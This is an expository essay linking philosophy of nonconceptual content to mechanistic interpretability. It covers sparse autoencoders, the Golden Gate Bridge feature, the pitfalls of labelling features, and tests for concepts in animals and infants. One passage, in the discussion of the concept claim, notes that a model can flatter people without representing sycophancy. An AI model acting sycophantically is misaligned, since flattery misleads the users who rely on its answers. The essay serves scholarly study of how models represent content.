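# Describing subconceptual representations in concept terms, and naming the features of neural networks

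## Concepts, features and labels: what is attributed to what

Describing a representation in concept terms means saying in ordinary words what it is about. A psychologist does this when she writes that an infant represents a toy behind a screen, as does an engineer who writes that part of a neural network represents a bridge. From here on, a *concept* is a way of thinking of something that a thinker can use in many different thoughts. Someone with the concept of a bridge can think that this bridge is long, that the river has no bridge, or that a fallen tree could serve as one. Philosophers disagree about how much more having a concept requires.

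Many representations seem to lack even this much structure, including those of infants, many animals, early vision and neural networks. They still have *content*, meaning that the world would have to be a certain way for them to be correct. Philosophers call a state's content *nonconceptual* if something can be in that state without having the concepts needed to express the content. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky used the related word *subconceptual* for a level of description whose elements are finer than the concepts people use for the task. The issue is practical in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, because researchers find components inside a network and have to name them.

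One such name, the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, became famous. In May 2024 a team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, broke down the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet into about 34 million components. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) gave this name to component number 31,164,353. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge. It also activates on pictures of the bridge, although the team used only text to find it. When the researchers set it to ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

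People can mean different things when they name a component after a concept. On one web page, Anthropic described "a feature sensitive to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge". On another, it reported that the researchers had found "the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge" inside the model. These assertions are very different, since we don't credit a smoke alarm with the concept of smoke just because it is sensitive to smoke.

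### Activations, directions and latents

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. The layers contain *neurons*, units that compute a weighted sum of their inputs, using learned weights, and apply a fixed function to the result. The numbers the network computes are its *activations*. All the activations at one point in the stack, for one token, form a list, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Templeton and colleagues took their activations from halfway through the model, in the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. Anthropic has not published the length of this list, but the philosopher Chalmers (2025) supposes 10,000 entries as an illustration in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*.

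A *direction* in this space is a fixed mixture of the entries, much as north-east is a mixture of north and east. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent meaningful properties as directions. In 10,000 dimensions, only 10,000 directions can be perpendicular to one another, but vastly more can be nearly perpendicular. The superposition hypothesis adds that networks use nearly perpendicular directions to represent more properties than they have dimensions, which causes some interference between those directions. That would explain why single neurons are hard to name. Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 randomly chosen neurons and found that a neuron typically activated in several unrelated contexts.

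A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network, which researchers train to find such directions. It rewrites the model's activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

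Here $i$ runs over the $F$ units of the SAE, its *latents*. The encoder weights $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}$ and the biases $b^{\text{enc}}$ fix how strongly each latent activates, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Every latent has its own direction $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$ in the model's activation space. Adding up the directions of the active latents, each in proportion to its activation, and a constant vector $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$ gives $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, an approximation to $\mathbf{x}$. Training minimises, on average over many activation vectors, the loss

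$$L(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} \ell_i\, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

where $\ell_i$ is the length of latent $i$'s direction vector. The first term penalises a poor approximation and the second penalises activation, so that most latents stay at zero on most tokens. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

The bridge component is a latent of this kind. It belongs to the SAE, and the direction that goes with it belongs to Claude. On average, fewer than 300 of the 34 million latents were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. That leaves up to 35% of the variance that no label on a latent could describe.

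Labels usually come from another language model, which reads passages that activate a latent and briefly describes what they have in common. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that such a label is based only on when the latent activates, not on how it affects the model's output.

### The thing inside and the thing outside

Interpretability papers use "feature" both for a latent, such as the bridge latent, and for what a latent responds to. This hides a distinction that philosophers of mind routinely make between a representation's *vehicle*, the internal state that carries a content as ink carries a word, and the content itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces the confusion over features to shifting between the two. Iwan Williams had earlier collected examples in a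 forum post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*. In an influential 2020 paper, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of something inside the network. The same paper also describes "neurons dedicated to recognizing dog related features", where the features belong to the dog. Nelson Elhage and colleagues used the word both ways in 2022 as well. They imagined an ideal classifier in which every neuron responds to one "specific visual feature", such as redness, but elsewhere they treated features as directions in activation space.

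*Scaling Monosemanticity* also uses "feature" inconsistently. Early on, it says that networks represent "meaningful concepts – referred to as features – as directions", which makes a feature both a concept and what a direction represents. A page later, describing the SAE's hidden layer, it says "we refer to the units" as features. The word therefore refers to the vehicle, the content and a kind of mental ability.

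Confusing vehicles with contents causes trouble because the two don't match one to one. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London when asked, but they found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Someone who counts features as vehicles will therefore report that about 40% of the boroughs are missing, while someone who asks what the model can represent will report that none are. The researchers take the gap as a sign that the model contains many more features than they found, some of which a larger SAE might extract. They also caution, about concepts in general, that a missing latent need not mean missing information, because several latents can together specify something that has no latent of its own, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" do for New York City.

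In this report, *feature* always means an internal state of a network (a neuron, a direction or a latent). A *property* is what a feature responds to or represents, in the input or the world. For the bridge latent, the property is roughly that the text or picture is about the Golden Gate Bridge. A *label* is the word or phrase someone attaches to a feature to say what it represents.

### Three claims that one label can carry

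A researcher who labels a latent "Golden Gate Bridge" might be making one of three claims. The *response claim* is only that the latent activates when the bridge comes up. The *representation claim* adds that the network uses the latent to stand for the bridge. The *concept claim* adds that this representation has the structure or the flexible use that a concept requires. Each stronger claim needs evidence that the weaker ones don't.

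To assess the response claim, one has to know the label's *precision*, which is the share of the feature's activations that fit the label, and its *recall*, which is the share of the cases fitting the label on which the feature activates. Templeton and colleagues measured something close to precision, which they called specificity. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about a thousand activating passages for each of four latents on a scale from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the passage) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the activating text). Strong activations of the bridge latent scored well, but weak ones occurred on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges, monuments, and much else. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that, by Templeton and colleagues' own grades, the median passage on which the latent activates has nothing to do with the bridge,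 and the label fits under 10% of activations. The 10% figure is rough because it was read by eye from the published graph, but the general pattern is not in dispute.

How much this counts against the label depends on why the weak activations occur. Templeton and colleagues suggest that activation strength might express the model's confidence that the bridge is present, in which case the label would still be accurate. They also suggest that the latent might respond weakly to things related to the bridge, that interference or a flaw in the SAE might add noise, or that the label might be slightly wrong, with the error showing up mostly at low activations. The grades do not show which explanation is correct. The researchers add that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, which is a reason to give them more weight while still taking the weaker ones into account.

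There is much less evidence on recall. Templeton and colleagues say they found it hard to measure because it requires an unbiased supply of text about the bridge. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek. In every case, the bridge latent had the highest average activation of all latents. So there is good evidence that the bridge is present when the latent activates strongly, but only a few favourable cases support the converse, that the latent activates strongly when the bridge is present.

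The representation claim is about function. For Williams and colleagues, a representation is an internal component whose function is to encode information about something external and thereby to drive appropriate behaviour. A latent could track mentions of the bridge perfectly without anything later in the network using it. Chalmers distinguishes information, a correlation with the input, from use, a role in what happens next. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in terms of causal inference. If a label predicts when a feature activates on new text, that is an association and does not confirm any causal role.

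Evidence of use comes from intervening, most often by *steering*, which means raising or lowering a feature's activation and observing how the output changes. The model that described itself as a bridge is an example. It is fairly strong evidence in one respect, because the researchers chose the label from contexts where the latent was active and then intervened where it was inactive. But they set the latent to ten times its maximum, far beyond anything that occurs in normal operation, so the result doesn't show what the latent contributes at ordinary strength. A further test would be to set it to zero in a passage about the bridge and see whether the model gets bridge-specific facts wrong while its answers about Alcatraz stay the same.

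Even that would leave a question about content. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a representation about cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Besides "the Golden Gate Bridge", candidates for the latent's content might include "the best-known sight in San Francisco" or "contexts where the words *Golden Gate* are likely to follow". An intervention can distinguish these candidates only if they predict different changes in the output.

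Nothing so far bears much on the concept claim. The philosopher Gareth Evans's generality constraint holds that anyone who can think "a is F" and "b is G" can also think "a is G" and "b is F". By a standard like this, the model would have to use the same representation of the bridge to represent that the bridge is red, that it is closed today, that it is older than some other bridge, and so on, even for properties the model has never seen paired with the bridge. An active bridge latent is compatible with any of these thoughts, or with none. Chalmers similarly points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

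Templeton and colleagues report that the latents whose directions lie closest to that of the bridge latent concern other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist regions in other countries are further still. The latents are therefore ordered by relatedness, as concepts might well be, but this does not show that they can combine. Chalmers is willing to count the bridge latent as a plausible concept but is more doubtful about the latent labelled "sycophancy". A model, like a person, can flatter someone without activating a concept of sycophancy, or even having one. The "sycophancy" label may therefore describe a disposition of the system rather than anything the system represents.

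### Freiesleben's two conditions

The philosopher of science Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, has offered a definition precise enough to test. He leaves aside what concepts are and starts from two roles they play. Someone who has learned a concept can tell fairly well what it applies to, and can do certain things with it. A child has learned addition if she solves moderately difficult sums that she has not seen before, and she may have learned it only in part, if she fails once a number is negative. A part $U$ of a prediction model then represents a learned concept $C$ if

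1. $U$ activates when the model receives instances of $C$, and
2. removing or manipulating $U$ takes away or changes the role of $C$ in the prediction.

Ronge and colleagues adopt these conditions as a working test for SAE latents, though Freiesleben himself doubts that individual units often meet them.

The two conditions support the representation claim but nothing stronger, and the first has a gap. Read strictly, it requires only recall, so a unit that activated on every input would meet it. The full response claim also requires precision. The second condition requires that the representation be used. Neither condition requires that the representation be able to recombine with others. Freiesleben mentions compositionality as a further role that one might require of concepts, but leaves it out.

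A latent can also meet both conditions for something other than what its label names. In the openly available model Llama 3.1, Ronge and colleagues examined a latent with the automatic label "references to coffee" and found that it also activated on "coffin". They then steered it strongly downwards and gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something. Without steering, the model's continuation mentioned a coffin, but with steering it used "casket" instead. Both results suggest that the latent represents something much closer to the letters "coff" than to the drink. Passing the test for one concept is therefore weak evidence for a label until rival concepts have been tested too.

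Freiesleben adds that he means representation in the scientific sense, not the mental one. The variable $m$ in Newton's law of gravitation represents mass and would pass both conditions, but nobody infers that the equation has the concept of mass. So "this latent represents the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge" can mean either that a human needs that concept to state what the latent represents, or that the model itself has the concept.

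That ambiguity raises the question of whether people can, in principle, use their own concepts to correctly describe a representation that has no conceptual structure. If they can, anyone labelling a feature still has to ask when such a description would lead readers who trust the label to expect the network to do things it will not do.

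## Describing a mental state with concepts its bearer lacks

Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether a correct description of a mental state can use concepts that its bearer lacks. For beliefs, the usual answer is no. For example, Anna may believe that her car is in the driveway. A physicist could describe the same situation in terms of particles, but it would be wrong to report that Anna believes something about particles, because she doesn't think about her car that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) uses a similar example to introduce the *conceptual constraint*, the principle that a description of what someone believes or says should use only concepts that person has.

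The constraint rests on two premises:

1. A description of a mental state should be as faithful as possible to how its bearer apprehends the world.
2. How the bearer apprehends the world depends on which concepts she has.

Philosophers who believe in nonconceptual content accept the first premise and reject the second. They think that people perceive more than their concepts allow them to think, so a description that used only the perceiver's own concepts would leave something out. Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, gives a musical example. A listener can hear middle C and the F sharp just above it, played together, as an augmented fourth or as a diminished fifth. In the first case she hears the upper note as the seventh of the scale, and in the second as the fourth. She may know no music theory, but a theorist can still describe her experience correctly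 with one of these terms and would misdescribe it with the other.

Other philosophers reject the first premise. Robert Stalnaker identifies the content of a belief with the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true. Very few people have the technical concepts of this theory, so on his account all content is nonconceptual. But such a set specifies only the conditions under which a thought is true, not how the thinker conceives of them. It therefore cannot distinguish the thought that bachelors are unmarried men from the thought that unmarried men are unmarried men, because both are true in every possible world.

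The dispute is also partly about the word "concept". Laurence and Margolis (2012), in *The Scope of the Conceptual*, warn that philosophers have never agreed on what counts as conceptual. On the least demanding view, anyone who can tell Fs from other things has the concept of an F, which would leave little nonconceptual content. Most of the arguments below assume a more demanding view.

### The argument from shades

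Gareth Evans, who introduced the notion of nonconceptual content in 1982, doubted that we have as many colour concepts as there are shades we can tell apart. People can distinguish millions of shades, while English has about eleven basic colour terms. Someone who is not a colour expert can see that two paint chips in very similar reds, red27 and red29, differ, although she would call both of them red. She has no concept of either shade, and Michael Tye points out that people in her position could not pick out red29 from a chart in a paint shop. But a description that captures the difference has to mention the particular shades, so the describer has to use concepts that the viewer lacks.

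John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that someone looking at a color chip does have a concept of its shade, which she could express by saying "that shade". This *demonstrative concept* is exactly as fine-grained as her experience because the chip supplies the detail.

It is doubtful whether "that shade" expresses a concept in the required sense. McDowell himself treats it as an ability to recognise the shade, which lasts at least briefly after the chip is gone. Sean Kelly calls this the re-identification condition and argues that anything worth calling a concept has to meet it. But memory for colour is much coarser than colour vision. Someone can see exactly how red27 looks and, moments later, be unable to say whether a new chip is red27 or red29. Some of McDowell's allies have proposed weakening the condition, and Philippe Chuard argues that no version of it is necessary. This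 is a reasonable position, since someone looking at the chip can think that this shade would suit the kitchen, that it is darker than her coat, and that she has never seen it before. She can use the concept in many thoughts, though perhaps only while she keeps looking. Peacocke accepts that demonstrative concepts can be this short-lived. He objects instead to the appeal to recognition, because nobody can recognise a shade on first seeing it, yet the first experience is as detailed as any later one.

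The priority objection comes from Heck's *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"* (2000). A person can think "that shade" because she sees the shade. If seeing it explains how she comes to have the concept, then seeing it cannot consist in using the concept. This objection does not depend on memory. Bill Brewer, who sides with McDowell, answers that having the experience consists in entertaining a content that includes "that shade", and does not cause her to have the concept.

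Peacocke gives two reasons for doubting that the way a shape looks could be the same thing as the concept "that shape". First, two objects can look exactly the same in shape, but the thought "that shape would make a good logo" is tied to the particular object in view. Second, "that shape" contains the general concept *shape*, which a perceiver does not seem to need in order to see shapes. One person may think of a figure as "that rectangle" and another as "that straight-sided figure" while both see it the same way.

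Even if McDowell's reply succeeded, it would show only that perceivers have enough concepts to match their experiences, whereas his position requires that they could not have the experiences without those concepts. Nonconceptualists can make the opposite mistake, which Laurence and Margolis call the conceptualization-reconceptualization fallacy. When someone sees red27 and judges that the chip is red, she applies a coarse concept to a detailed experience, but the experience itself may have involved different concepts. The shades show that experience is not limited to people's lasting, general colour concepts, but they do not settle whether a more fleeting ability counts as a concept.

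### Learning, illusions and analog content

Suppose a child learns what a pyramid is by looking at one. Peacocke argues that her experience alone must make it rational for her to apply the new concept, because *pyramid* is a concept people can apply just by looking. But the experience cannot already include that concept, or she would have nothing to learn. Roskies (2004), in *Enzo and Me*, concludes that anyone who thinks experience is entirely conceptual must hold that concepts are innate, which she considers biologically and psychologically implausible.

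A conceptualist could reply that the child sees the pyramid by means of simpler concepts, such as *edge* and *triangle*. But then the conceptualist must explain how the child acquired those concepts, and any simpler ones behind them, until the explanation reaches concepts that nobody learned. The more unlearned concepts the reply requires, the weaker it is. A few concepts for edges and directions could be innate, but it is much harder to believe that people are born with concepts for every quality they might learn to recognise, such as the timbre of a clarinet.

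Roskies also points out that, for conceptualists, the same wine must taste different to a novice and a connoisseur, because only the connoisseur has concepts for its tannins and its hint of butterscotch. Nonconceptualists can say that the wine may taste exactly the same to both and that only their judgements differ.

The waterfall illusion provides a weaker argument. After someone stares at a waterfall for a while, a stationary object seems to her to be both moving and not moving. In 1988 Tim Crane argued that the content of this experience is contradictory, and that conceptual content cannot be contradictory because nobody can believe a contradiction. But people do believe things that could not be true, for example that there is a largest prime number. Crane's premise therefore holds at best for blatant contradictions, and even there the reason may have more to do with what a rational person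 will accept than with which contents consist of concepts.

Another argument relies on Fred Dretske's distinction between analog and digital representation. A state carries the information that something is F in digital form if it carries no further information about that thing, apart from what being F entails, and in analog form if it carries more. The belief that a cup is yellow need not specify its shape or exact shade, but someone who sees a yellow cup also sees some shape and some particular shade. Nonconceptualists infer that thought is digital and perception analog. However, whether a state counts as digital or analog depends on the choice of F. If F is the most detailed property that the experience attributes to the cup, the experience carries no further information about the cup and is therefore digital. The contrast is only in the amount of detail, so the argument adds little to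 the one about shades.

Peacocke also observes that someone who sees a table at a definite distance doesn't normally see it as being a certain number of centimetres or inches away. "The table looks two metres away" can correctly report her experience even though she doesn't experience the distance in metres.

### Can a nonconceptual experience justify a belief?

McDowell's main argument is about reasons. When someone says she believes the cup is yellow because of how it looks, she is giving a reason for her belief and not just a cause. A rational thinker must be able to examine whether her experience supports her belief, and McDowell holds that she could not do this if the experience had any nonconceptual content. If he is right, any description of an experience that justifies a belief has to meet the conceptual constraint.

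Heck, in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, agrees that the way things look can be a reason, but denies that every state involved in reasoning has to be conceptual. One example is the cognitive map, the mental layout that people use to find their way around. Suppose someone's map has a kiosk on a certain corner, but she finds a phone box there. She adds the phone box to her map and moves or removes the kiosk. Heck sees no reason to deny that this revision is rational. Describing it as rational requires saying how she took her surroundings to be before and after the revision, and that means describing a change in content. Yet Heck argues that cognitive maps do not have conceptual content. McDowell could reply that updating a map is not reasoning in his sense unless she can reflect on it. The case therefore does not refute him, but it does show that "rational" covers more than inference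 from one belief to another.

Peacocke accepts that thinkers can examine the link between experience and belief, but he denies that the experience must therefore be conceptual. Someone can ask, "Is something's looking that way a reason for judging that it's square?" The words "that way" express a concept, but the way of looking they refer to need not consist of concepts. Someone can likewise think about a stone, although stones don't consist of concepts.

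Peacocke also explains why the belief is reasonable. Part of having the concept *square* is being disposed to apply it when a figure looks a certain way. If a right-angled figure with four straight sides looks symmetrical about the lines that bisect its sides, that makes it rational to judge that the figure is a square, and if it looks symmetrical about the lines that bisect its angles, that makes it rational to judge that it is a regular diamond. In both cases, the judgment is true if the figure is the way it looks.

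Brewer objects that a thinker must be able to recognise her reasons as reasons. He thinks Peacocke can allow for this only through a roundabout inference: I am in a state of a certain kind, states of that kind are reasons to believe something, so I have a reason to believe it. Peacocke agrees that this would be unacceptable but denies that he needs it. The thinker moves from the object's having a property, which she perceives in a certain way, to the object's being square, and neither is about her own mind. Heck worries that if nonconceptual experience could influence thought only when people think about the experience itself, the view would resemble the old theory that we perceive inner sense-data instead of objects. Peacocke can avoid this because his thinker judges that the figure is square without thinking about how it looks, and needs the phrase "that way" only if she later reflects.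 McDowell may still be right that experience is conceptual, but the need to examine one's reasons does not show it.

### The state view and the content view

Philosophers have used the word "nonconceptual" for two different claims, which Heck distinguished in 2000 and again in 2007. On the *state view*, someone can be in a perceptual state without having the concepts needed to specify its content. On the *content view*, which is stronger, perceptions have a different kind of content from beliefs. Heck points out that the argument from shades supports only the state view. It shows that a novice can see red27 without having the concept, but her perception might still have the same content as an expert's belief that the chip is red27.

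On the state view, "the chip on the left is red27" can express exactly what the novice's experience represents. A reader would go wrong only by assuming that the novice could think the same thing. On the content view, the content may have no parts that correspond to the sentence's subject and predicate. The sentence can then be true in exactly the circumstances in which the experience is accurate and still suggest the wrong structure.

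Heck explains why the structure matters even if the description is true when it ought to be. Heck imagines someone who assigns a number to every belief and calls the number its content. This would distinguish different beliefs, but it would make the relations between them look arbitrary. Someone who believes that *a* is F and that all Fs are G will tend to believe that *a* is G. Beliefs also seem to recombine as Evans's generality constraint requires. These patterns make sense if the contents of beliefs have parts that recur in different beliefs.

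By the same standard, a description should not add structure that explains nothing. Heck compares a mental map of Boston with a list of sentences that state every spatial relation on the map. Nothing in the map determines the order of the sentences. Every sentence has a negation, but no map is the negation of a map of Boston, and no map shows "either this layout or that one". A list can also place two objects at the same location, which a map cannot. Heck suggests that visual experience resembles a map in these respects, but stresses that this is an empirical question.

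Toribio, in *Compositionality, Iconicity, and Perceptual Nonconceptualism*, considers the objection that this confuses vehicle and content, since the map seems to lack negation rather than what it represents. She rejects the objection because, if we ascribe content to explain behaviour, the structural features of a state that affect behaviour are relevant to what kind of content it has. Her defence depends on that assumption about why we ascribe content. Under it, a structural feature that made no difference to what the bearer does would be no evidence about content.

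José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2007 that the state view is untenable on its own. If perceptions and beliefs have the same kind of content, it is puzzling that only beliefs require concepts. A difference in content would explain this. Saying that concepts play a role in how beliefs function only restates the difference, and it is unclear why the conscious feel of perception should make concepts unnecessary. Toribio reached the same conclusion in 2008 from the first premise behind the conceptual constraint. A description has to be faithful to how a creature apprehends the world, which depends on the creature's cognitive capacities, so it would be wrong to ascribe conceptual content to a creature without conceptual capacities.

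Sanhueza Rodríguez (2021), in *Nonconceptualism and content independence*, defends the state view by noting that some philosophers regard perception as a direct relation to objects, with no content at all. They can agree that perceiving requires no concepts, so that claim implies nothing about the content of perception. Stalnaker's followers can resist the argument in another way, because they do not accept its first premise. Which content to ascribe may also depend on what one wants to explain. De Sá Pereira (2015), in *Relativizing the Opposition between Content and State Nonconceptualism*, contrasts explaining how a thing appears from one point of view with explaining how animals of the same species attend to it together from different ones. The second explanation requires a coarser content that the animals can share.

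Bermúdez's argument is an inference to the best explanation, so a better explanation could overturn it. Toribio's argument is harder to resist for anyone who accepts its first premise and thinks that perceptions have content. Anyone who holds both views should not expect a perception's content to have the grammar of the sentence they use to describe it.

### Zero-crossings and tacit grammar

Cognitive scientists also ascribe content to *subpersonal* states, which belong to part of a person's mental machinery rather than to the person as a whole. A well-known example comes from David Marr's computational theory of vision. Along a line that runs from a dark region of an image into a light one, the brightness $I(x)$ at point $x$ changes fastest at the boundary. The slope $I'(x)$ therefore peaks there, and the second derivative $I''(x)$ passes through zero as it changes from positive to negative.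 This point is called a *zero-crossing*. In Marr's theory, early visual states register zero-crossings and later stages use them to determine what is in view, even though most people who can see don't have the concept of a zero-crossing.

Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition do something similar when they credit speakers with tacit knowledge of grammar. English speakers know at once that in "He thinks John is clever", "he" does not refer to John. Linguists explain this with a rule that uses notions of sentence structure most speakers have never come across.

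According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states representing zero-crossings and grammatical rules are nonconceptual because they are cut off from the rest of what a person believes. A speaker can't combine a tacit rule with her other beliefs to draw conclusions. Being unconscious isn't enough to make a state nonconceptual. Most people seldom think about the fact that the earth goes round the sun, but they still need the concepts *earth* and *sun* to believe it.

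Athanassios Raftopoulos and Vincent Müller go further and claim that this kind of insulation is both necessary and sufficient for nonconceptual content. Some evidence suggests that it isn't necessary. In a 2006 experiment, Hansen and colleagues asked people to adjust the colour of a pictured banana until it looked grey. Participants made it slightly blue, and a banana that really was grey still looked yellowish to them. Their knowledge of bananas apparently affected what they saw. But Fiona Macpherson argues that someone without the relevant concepts could have the same type of experience by seeing something slightly yellower. A concept can therefore help cause an experience that does not require it.

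McDowell and John Searle deny that subpersonal states literally have content, and hold that the visual system behaves only *as if* it represented zero-crossings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this view conflicts with the practice of cognitive scientists and with several philosophical analyses of that practice. The appeal to practice isn't decisive by itself, because biologists also talk about selfish genes without thinking that genes have motives. The appeal is stronger if ascribing content explains something, especially if it distinguishes correct states from mistaken ones.

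Theories that define content by biological function attempt this. If a mechanism evolved to detect edges, it makes a mistake when it responds to a sudden change in brightness that no edge caused, such as a sharp shadow on a smooth floor. On such a theory, the state represents an edge, although the theorist may name it after the zero-crossing that the system uses to find the edge. The shadow produces a zero-crossing but no edge is there, so the state is mistaken only if it represents an edge. Someone who holds the "as if" view could accept these facts about function and still reserve the word "content" for people, but she would then need another word for what is mistaken in the shadow case.

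### Scenario content

If the describer's concepts need not be the perceiver's, it should be possible to specify what someone perceives without suggesting that she has those concepts. Peacocke developed the most detailed method in 1992 and called the result *scenario content*. It has four steps:

1. Choose an origin in the perceiver's body, such as the centre of her chest, and axes that run in front of her, to her side and upwards.
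2. For each point around her that she can tell apart from its neighbours, say whether her experience represents a surface there. If it does, give the surface's orientation, solidity, hue, brightness and saturation.
3. Collect all the ways of filling the space around her that fit this specification. This collection is the content of her experience.
4. Place the origin and axes in the real world, where her body is. Her experience is correct if the space around her is in fact filled in one of these ways.

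If $C$ is the collection and $w$ is how the space around her is actually filled, the experience is correct exactly when $w \in C$.

The describer uses concepts such as *saturation* and *axis* to pick out the collection, but the collection does not contain those concepts. Measuring in inches or in centimetres would give the same collection. The method also works for shades, because the second step can be as detailed as what the perceiver can see.

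Peacocke's scenario content, which specifies how the space around the perceiver is filled in, does not capture everything about how things look. A square turned by 45 degrees can look like a tilted square or an upright diamond, even though the space is filled in the same way in both cases. Peacocke therefore adds a second layer, *proto-propositional content*, which includes properties and relations such as symmetry about the sides or about the angles. The perceiver doesn't need the concept of symmetry to experience the figure as symmetrical in one of these ways. Tye thinks we don't need to posit different ways of perceiving the figure, since the experience could simply represent a further property of it, being tilted in one case and upright in the other.

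Scenario content also has a limited range. It suits vision and perhaps the early stages of visual processing, but it cannot specify a rule of grammar, because such a rule is not about how the space around someone is filled. Adrian Cussins instead specifies the content of experience by what the perceiver can do in her surroundings.

### What a correct description allows a reader to infer

A correct description of a mental state lets the reader infer when the state would be mistaken. If someone's experience represents three posts as standing in a straight line, the experience is mistaken when the middle post is set back. This is true whether or not she has the concept of a straight line, so it is not by itself evidence that she has or lacks the concept.

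Peacocke uses a case of this kind to show what else having the concept would involve. Imagine a creature that can judge whether three things are in line only by looking at them or by consulting its cognitive map. The description "represents them as being in a straight line" is correct, but for someone who has the concept, there is no fixed limit on what could count as evidence. Even a child who lays a straight stick along three posts, because she cannot tell by looking, understands that there is more than one way to find out whether they are in line. Peacocke describes this as the difference between content that is objective and content that the thinker also conceives of as objective. The correctness of the description alone gives no reason to expect the creature to treat the stick as evidence. Evidence on animals and infants bears on the further question of whether a creature could have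 such contents without having any concepts at all.

Readers may also wrongly assume that a state makes everything in its description available for use. Heck gives the example of looking at six coasters on a table and having to count them to know how many there are. The experience in a sense represents six coasters, since all of them are in view, but Heck would say that it represents the number only *implicitly*, meaning that some further process has to extract it. What an experience represents *explicitly* is available to such processes as input.

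The same distinction applies to the word "blue", which correctly describes how both the sky and the deep sea look. Heck suspects that the two experiences have no component in common. On this view, each explicitly represents one very specific shade, and the similarity emerges only later, when the perceiver classifies what she sees. Testing this would require examining what the visual system passes on when someone answers "What colour is it?" and checking whether it includes the same element for the sky as for the sea.

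## Testing whether an animal or infant has a concept

Western scrub jays hide food and come back for it later. In 1998 the psychologists Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let some jays bury wax worms, which the birds prefer, and peanuts, which keep longer, in trays of sand. Jays that had learned how fast worms rot looked for the worms after 4 hours but for the peanuts after 124 hours. The experimenters had removed the food before the search, so smell could not guide the birds.

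The jays seem to represent where the worms are. It is harder to say whether they have the concept of a worm, because some of the tests philosophers and psychologists use are much stricter than others.

### Four tests

On the weakest test, a creature has the concept of an F if it can tell Fs from other things and act accordingly. The jays pass easily. So do the pigeons that Richard Herrnstein and colleagues trained in 1976 to peck at slides showing a tree, since the birds also did well on slides they had never seen. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this test leaves hardly any room for nonconceptual representation.

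The philosopher Elisabeth Camp proposed a more demanding test in 2009, under which thinkers have concepts if they can recombine their representational abilities into many different thoughts, and can do so when the things they are thinking about are absent. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug & play devices*, likewise stresses the ability to work out what to do, or what is true, when nothing in the current input prompts the thought. Most experiments do not test this ability because they give participants a stimulus and ask them to categorise it.

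Clayton and Dickinson's jays could not see the worms, but they could see the trays, which may have prompted them to search. In a 2007 experiment, Caroline Raby and colleagues taught jays that they would get breakfast if they woke up in one compartment but not in another. One evening, the birds unexpectedly got food they could store, and they put more of it in the compartment without breakfast. This looks like thinking about tomorrow, although the jays might only have linked that compartment with hunger.

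Evans's generality constraint concerns recombination alone. Evans regarded the thought that *a* is F as "the exercise of two separable capacities", one for thinking of *a* and one for thinking of something as F. Each capacity should therefore be available for other thoughts. Let $N$ be the set of objects that someone can think about and $P$ the set of properties she can think of things as having. The constraint is then

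$$\text{for every } a \in N \text{ and every } F \in P, \text{ she can think that } a \text{ is } F.$$

Someone who can think about five objects and four properties should be able to think all 20 thoughts that pair one of the objects with one of the properties. She need not believe these thoughts or ever have them. Evans also exempted combinations that make no sense, so a person who cannot think that Tuesday is bald can still pass the test.

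Martin Davies describes a creature that would fail such a test because it has a detector for hawks diving on beetles but cannot represent a beetle diving on a hawk. We need the words "hawk" and "beetle" to describe what the detector responds to, but the creature has no separate abilities that correspond to them.

The jays do better than this, because they can apparently represent either food in any hiding place, buried recently or long ago. But it is unclear whether they could use the same representation of worms for anything besides storing and finding food, such as representing that worms are softer than peanuts. They meet the constraint only if it allows a limited range of combinations. *The generality of particular thought* criticises two arguments for Evans's strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker one, so it is not obvious that a limited range should count as failure.

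The most demanding test requires language. John McDowell connects having a concept with being able to justify the judgments one makes with it, which he thinks people do in words. Animals can be disposed to draw correct inferences without being able to say why they are correct. *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience*, which José Luis Bermúdez co-wrote, explains that on this view such a disposition is not enough. A thinker must be sensitive to reasons as reasons, which requires mastery of a language.

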